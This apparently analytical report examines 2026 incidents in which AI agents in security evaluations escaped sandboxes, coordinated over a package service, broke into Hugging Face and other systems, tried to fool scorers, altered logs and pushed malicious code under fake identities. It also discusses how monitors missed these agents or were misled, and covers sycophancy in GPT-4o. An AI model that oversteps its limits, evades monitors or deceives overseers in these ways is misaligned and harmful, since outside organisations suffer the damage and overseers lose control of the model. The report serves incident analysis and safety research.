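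OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, which works if every harmful sequence contains at least one step that looks harmful. That assumption failed in another case, when the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt, but the model got around it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It described this plan openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that, for long-running models, monitoring must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

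OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions, made those sessions easier for users to inspect, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The situations came from failures that staff had already noticed, so the replay could not show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command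 timed out. The damage might have been small anyway, but the rating seems to be based partly on the lucky timeout.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier, so by around the start of July some people at OpenAI knew that a persistent model might look for a way out of a restricted environment. By then they had also built a monitor for one setting where this had happened, but the company's cybersecurity tests ran without such a monitor.

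### From the first notes to the break-in

The Hugging Face case began with agents in training and continued in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which they also used as a message board. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking others for a file it needed. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

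| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service | They took it offline, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it |
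| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the break-in |

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They set up a new message board that day and first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI learned nine days later that its own agents were responsible.

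METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, is the main source for the scale of the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that lacked its usual safeguards in these tests.

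Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the board more often when they had a larger reasoning budget. METR adds that ExploitGym's creators think roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way.

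Evaluators normally treat an unsolved task as a sign of limited ability. Here, agents stuck on unsolved tasks showed far more hacking ability outside the test than the test could have measured. A team that looked only at scores could have recorded a task as unsolved while its agent was helping to attack another company. Larger budgets, which evaluators use to avoid underestimating a model, also gave the agents more time to misbehave.

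The investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. They expected the scorer to check their methods, but OpenAI's version did not. A monitor built to notice stolen answers might therefore miss agents that already have the answers and are looking for a way to disguise how they got them.

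### The beliefs behind the gaps

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Staff had seen the behaviour in May and June, so the problem then seems to have been more a failure to act. In July, it was more that OpenAI missed the signs, because agents worked for days without triggering an alert that led anyone to stop them.

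OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says it had mainly used them for internal coding work "rather than research workloads", and that they also covered many training runs but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

OpenAI does not explain that priority. Its staff may have thought that agents writing code for the company could do real damage, while agents in a sandbox could not. That would have been reasonable, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it made the monitoring plan depend on the sandbox working, even though a monitor is most useful when the sandbox fails.

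OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads what an agent writes, which shouldn't lower the agent's score unless the agent notices the monitor and behaves differently. OpenAI also gave the agents a simpler general prompt than its products use. In later experiments, it found that the agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the product's usual prompt and software. The set-up the evaluators chose to measure capability therefore also affected propensity.

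The restart on 7 July is the clearest sign of a wrong belief about the agents' propensities. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, which would have been enough if the agents had found a single flaw by chance. But these agents tended to look for flaws whenever they got stuck, and the restarted tests still included the tasks that no model had solved. Agents found another way out within hours. OpenAI's leaders may not have had a considered view of the agents' propensities, because they did not know about the message board, but in practice they chose a fix suited to faulty software.

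The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. The alert was about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections to see which are open, and the setting of a hacking test suggested a harmless cause. However, the responders also found agents using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, which the test did not call for. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, or why on-call staff thought the run could continue.

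When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked whether it was a victim. Its account doesn't mention anyone asking at that point whether its own agents were the attackers. By then, responders had linked ExploitGym agents to a compromised internal service, so this was a plausible explanation. The possibility may have been missing from their list of explanations, much as a flat battery was missing from the shortened fault tree.

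OpenAI says its present monitors would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is probably true, since the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also has not published how often the monitors raise false alarms. The agents had reached the internet about three days before the breach, so "more than a day" could be a cautious figure, or the monitors could have missed the earliest signs.

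An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Suppose the new monitors have a 95% chance of raising an alert in time, and staff have a 50% chance of stopping the run when they get one. The break-in would then be prevented about 48% of the time. On 27 June, staff allowed an ambiguous case to continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This makes a pause the default, so the decision should depend less on what the person on duty believes about the model.

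### Warnings before July

Some OpenAI staff had apparently raised the right concern in advance. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no security measures. Marcus blames greed.

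If this account is right, OpenAI did not simply fail to imagine the danger. But executives who choose speed over monitoring may do so because they think the danger is unlikely. Monitoring is worth its cost C if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that it prevents a disaster and L is the cost of the disaster. Suppose L is $500 million. If monitoring costs $1 million, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2%. If it also delays a release and the total cost is $50 million, p has to be above 10%. An executive who puts p at 2% would approve the monitor in the first case and reject it in the second. From the rejection alone, outsiders can't tell whether the executive had a low p or a high C.

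After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and began to require reasoning monitors for all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring had not become any cheaper, so OpenAI's leaders must have raised their estimate of p or L. This hints at an explanation based on beliefs, but a company in a public scandal also has other reasons to look careful.

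People in different departments of a company can also hold different beliefs about its models. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk on 1 July about how the company protects its sandboxes. The engineer warned that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by taking control of the system. Four days earlier, on-call staff had let a run continue in which agents were using a package service as a route through the network.

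Outside researchers at METR had published similar evidence in May 2026 in their Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside leading companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes.

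METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents: 18 from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two that companies shared anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. An AI model graded the severity of all the incidents. METR chose its 18 from more than 100 cases of cheating because they seemed the most interesting, so the list can't show how often agents misbehave. Still, agents from several companies sometimes ignored their limits, which should have been enough to cast doubt on any plan that assumed they would not.

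No agent in the 44 cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had not applied its reasoning monitors to the tests, and the agents had begun to tamper with records. METR found altered records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, though all the alterations were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR and OpenAI may have meant different logs, but OpenAI had supplied the transcripts METR studied. If agents get better at tampering, the belief that monitors can rely on the logs could also become outdated.

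### Engineering, cost and escalation

Part of the failure can be explained without reference to beliefs about AI. The agents relied on previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI had given many of them the same login for the package service. Jason Keirstead, a security executive whom The Stack interviewed in July, argued that the sandboxes should never have had access to such a service and that agents should have had to request packages from someone outside. That rule would have blocked the main route regardless of what engineers thought the agents might do.

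Keirstead also said there appeared to have been no monitoring of the environment beyond recordings of the model's output. The later reports show that this was overstated, because security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Those tools monitored the network, servers and accounts, so they could detect unusual activity, but staff had to work out what caused it.

The engineering explanation also partly involves beliefs. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Companies often accept known weaknesses if they think nobody capable will look for them. An internal package service may be safe enough for employees and weak models, but not for a thousand agents that can find new flaws. Still, the usual advice is to give every program as little access as possible, because people's estimates of a threat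 are unreliable.

Cost may have mattered as well. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. That was a detailed investigation with repeated experiments, so a monitor that reads each transcript once should cost far less. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, some for days, so reading everything they wrote would still have been expensive.

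Poor escalation is perhaps the best-documented rival explanation. One team saw the message board in late May and on-call responders found it on 27 June, yet the leaders handling the July incident did not know it existed or did not understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and passed them on. The published record doesn't show whether the people who knew about the board interpreted it correctly but failed to reach anyone with authority, or thought it too trivial to report. In the second case, a belief would have caused the poor escalation.

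The evidence for a mistaken belief is therefore stronger for some decisions than for others. OpenAI itself said it had focused its monitors elsewhere, and the restart on 7 July shows that it thought the environment was safe enough again. The record for May and June describes what staff saw and did but contains very little about what they thought.

### What the investigators could not examine

METR's investigation does not fill that gap, because the seven questions it agreed on with OpenAI were about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. They did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or the company's planned remedies. Nearly all the evidence about what OpenAI's evaluators believed therefore comes from OpenAI.

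In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report includes essentially no reasoning by its employees. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that the report also omits the exact prompt the agents received. METR says the agents were instructed to exploit only one specified flaw in their target. Without the full prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators also thought to forbid attacks on other systems.

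Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object to the conditions of the outside investigation. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices. The company chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although the trouble had started in May and continued until 19 July. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. Jackson and Ford accept that there may have been legitimate reasons for the limits, but think a company should not decide who investigates it and what they see. METR praised OpenAI's openness and stood by its conclusions. It also admitted that its staff's worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

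The investigators' own coverage was also limited at first. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. They didn't get a broader set until the third visit, when OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by whether an agent had used the message board. According to Jackson and Ford, one of the investigators wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" with the fuller data. The first search had mostly returned evidence about the break-in, and the larger effort to fool the scorer became clearer when the selection no longer depended on what OpenAI already suspected.

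There was so much text that the investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that its AI readers had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

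More evidence about what staff believed and decided would have to come from employees willing to describe their own mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, one as METR's technical contact. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR. The three denied wrongdoing and said that such firings make colleagues afraid to speak.

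In August, OpenAI called the intrusion "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared message board may well be rare, but AISI and Anthropic also reported agents acting outside their tests in 2026, and more cases from OpenAI soon followed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered a first group in mid-September. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notification doesn't necessarily mean a break-in, so this is not a count of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

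Outsiders found some of the cases first. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described research that uncovered attacks OpenAI had not disclosed and suggested that some agents might still have been active in September. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. When OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion an outlier in August, it was comparing the intrusion only with the incidents it had found by then.

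## Case reports from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of a sandbox. In the cases that AISI and Anthropic reported the same summer, the agents already had internet access, so they didn't need to break out. AISI had given it to them on purpose, while Anthropic believed they didn't have it.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The models had internet access and ran without the developers' filters against hacking, because AISI wanted to see what each could do for a capable attacker. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into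 a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs in which a model went beyond its task were all Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 3% of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without incident. Evaluators who decide after a few runs without incident that a model can safely have internet access may have seen no incidents only by chance.

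AISI's explanation includes three decisions by its own staff, and each one implies a belief about the models.

| Decision | Belief | Evidence for the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Allow open internet access | The risk was still acceptable, as it had been with earlier models | AISI says so |
| Give no instructions to leave outsiders alone | Models with alignment training might not need them | AISI says the need was unclear |
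| Build no monitor for the evaluation | Nothing was likely to happen that staff would have to stop at once | Inferred from the decision |

The judgement about internet access is the clearest outdated belief in these incidents. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access. It left access open here so that agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people.

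Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined internet access with disabled filters. Hindsight bias may have made the outcome look more obvious than it was, but AISI knew both facts before the test began.

A later Anthropic experiment bears on the belief about instructions, which concerned the models' propensities. Anthropic replayed parts of a different Mythos 5 incident with and without a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. Instructions would therefore probably have helped AISI, but a single sentence at the start of a run lasting many hours might have had little effect by the end.

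In some of the runs in AISI's incident, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. Other agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed, so the error only partly explains the incident. The Hugging Face case also involved hard or impossible tasks, which AISI thinks push models towards transgressive solutions.

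### What stopped the agents

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The monitoring covered unusual network traffic from any source, so it could detect the transfers even though nobody had expected an agent to attack outsiders.

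People outside AISI also helped. A human reviewer refused to approve the malicious code, even though false identities had vouched for it, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment. Neither had any reason to think the contributor was a well-trained model in a supervised test. They saw a stranger offering odd code and treated it with ordinary caution. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

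AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access instead of treating it as the default. This should make an outdated belief easier to catch, since someone must restate it for each new test.

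### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It found three incidents by the next day and a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that makes security tests for AI developers. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target.

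| Model | What happened | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Lost contact with its target and broke into another organisation's systems | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used one company's leaked credentials | Simulated |
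| Internal research model | Lost its target and broke into another organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false. The evaluators thus passed their mistaken belief on to the models, which gave the models a reason to treat any real system they found as simulated. The prompts also didn't say which systems were off limits.

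Anthropic has since asked outside testers to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. If the network is misconfigured, an instruction still makes sense, but a claim may be false and can mislead the model.

The early version of Opus 4.6 is a partial exception to the pattern of reckless persistence. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. An evaluator who saw only the break-in could easily overestimate how persistent the model had been.

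### Searching where access seemed possible

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It used AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and the missed set contained the fourth incident.

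That incident happened in January 2026, while the earliest of the other three happened in April. No one could have found it in the 141,006 transcripts. The original mistake was a belief about which tests could reach the internet, and the first search relied on a similar belief. Haste and an unreliable search tool also contributed to the omission, so expectation bias doesn't fully explain it.

The affected organisations were unlikely to correct the mistake. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

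Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so the search no longer depended on a list of tests that staff thought had access. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

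The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The result is good evidence that there weren't dozens more such incidents, but weaker evidence that there were none.

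Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four further kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction on data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the four incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact.

### How Anthropic's interpretation changed

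In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). Anthropic argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a security failure and two problems with the models. The full assessment on 9 September identified these problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

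Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Three kinds of experiment changed its view of Mythos 5.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap must come from asking the question, because nobody had asked the model during the incident. The internal research model provides a fairer comparison, since it had spent a long time considering whether its environment was real, but the gap was still large. It judged 31% of the evidence to be real at the time, while fresh copies judged 66% to be real.

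The researchers also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let Mythos 5 continue. When it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, the edits raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If Mythos 5 had been going ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, that share should have fallen. Telling it bluntly that the system was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the software there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

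Mythos 5 gave different answers depending on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of unstated doubt, but considers this evidence weak.

These experiments are limited because the replays began partway through a transcript full of earlier misconduct, which the model may have just continued, and because AI graders classified most of the answers. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Still, the experiments give good reason to reject the July explanation for Mythos 5. They apply less well to Opus 4.7, because that model openly described its target as real. It seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it stopped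 when researchers inserted a note forbidding access.

The experiments also undermined the most encouraging evidence in the July report, which was that the newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. In July, Anthropic had warned against drawing conclusions from three cases, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

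Anthropic may have found it easier to attribute the incidents to a faulty set-up than to its own model. It also had only a week between finding and reporting them. It published the evidence against its first explanation within six weeks.

### A monitor that accepted the same explanation

One of Anthropic's AI monitors made a mistake much like the one in the July report. The company ran it on the incident transcripts to see what it would have caught. When the transcripts included Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the incidents as having no real stakes. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had biased the monitor's judgment of the actions, much as knowing which treatment a patient received can bias an assessor in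 a medical trial.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't always work, though. For the internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and it flagged nothing when given the actions alone. Developers could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when either version raises an alarm, but this would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

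Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch these behaviours. But it built them after the incidents, as OpenAI did with its improved monitors, so this is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar failures.

### The combination nobody had tested

Anthropic's pre-release tests for misaligned behaviour did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. Anthropic had never used a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. It built one after the incidents, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

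At a rate of 82%, two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. The failure was therefore in the scope of the testing, since very little effort would have been enough if someone had thought of the right test. But the people who designed this test already knew what had gone wrong. If evaluators had to consider just ten features that an exercise might or might not have, there would be 1,024 combinations, and in the spring they had no reason to single out this one.

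The 82% comes from runs in which an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it also doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would do harm in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had stated, correctly in this case, that at least part of its environment was fake.

The same problem makes it hard to tell how much the newer models have improved. Anthropic thinks better training probably explains their lower rates. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised they were being tested. If recognition is the reason, evaluators who now trust these models with more access could be repeating AISI's mistake.

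Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier reports, but had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable.

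Anthropic now says removing those tasks was a mistake based on imperfect information. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The decision would have been reasonable if the alignment tests had covered the situations that mattered, but they didn't include the one in which Mythos 5 later did worst.

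### Wrong belief or plain misconfiguration

AISI's case is stronger evidence than Anthropic's that beliefs about models cause failures. AISI staff knew that internet access was open and accepted the risk because of how they expected models to behave. In Anthropic's case, the most important wrong belief was about the test environment. If Irregular's exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, these incidents would not have happened, whatever anyone thought of Claude.

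The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. The incidents' shared supplier, Irregular, is evidence for this view. OpenAI also reported that its models broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests after they were mistakenly given internet access.

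The supplier's role explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved as they did there or why nobody noticed the January incident until August. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Evaluators who expected a model to attack whatever it could reach would probably have checked the network before each test, set explicit limits and watched the runs.

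Anthropic's security priorities suggest that it saw the main danger outside evaluations. In April, it began a company-wide effort to harden its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It monitored its internal coding agents, but says that this work "missed" evaluations, particularly those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. A random 10% sample of transcripts would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

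It's also unclear how accidental the open connection was. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*) that the test environments had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic describes a misconfiguration that neither side knew about, though it also mentions a misunderstanding with Irregular. If the source is right, the access was intentional, and the failure came partly from what each company assumed about the other's plans.

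### METR's reviews

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. By early December 2026, METR had published neither review.

METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those of METR's investigation at OpenAI, where OpenAI chose the period that investigators could examine. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as an employee, for safety reviews.

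METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic, but neither investigates the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on a company report from August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the incident review could also be unable to see key evidence.

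For now, nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which chose the transcripts, designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Its reports describe in detail what the models wrote about their environment, but give much less detail about what Anthropic's and Irregular's staff assumed when they set up the tests. METR can now ask Anthropic's employees directly about those assumptions.

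## Observation of deployed assistants: harms outside the test plan

Anyone would recognise the worst actions in the AISI and Anthropic incidents as harmful once they saw them. Chat assistants can also do harm in ordinary conversations, where nobody is attacking anything and the user may be enjoying the exchange. Evaluators who build tests around misuse tend to miss this kind of harm, because they assume danger starts with a user who wants something forbidden.

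### Bing Chat and the two-hour conversation

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group early access to a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023), the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, or answer in a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

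Microsoft had mainly expected people to look things up, but some chatted for two hours. The company wrote that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, likewise said in NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* that the company had not expected hours-long conversations about personal matters. In the first week, 71% of users gave the AI-written search answers a thumbs-up, but those ratings provided no information about long conversations.

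Microsoft soon limited sessions to five exchanges. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023) reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even so, a sample of 300 typical conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one that long. Few long conversations went badly, so testers might have needed many of them to see the problem, but they apparently had hardly any. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* (2023) says that internal testing would not typically find such sessions, and that the company was running a preview to discover unusual uses. That is a fair argument for limited previews, but it means that users were the first to encounter the problem.

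### An update that users liked

Two years later, OpenAI made a similar mistake that affected far more users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company used before releasing such updates.

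| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no problem |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seems helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt it was "slightly" off |
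| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

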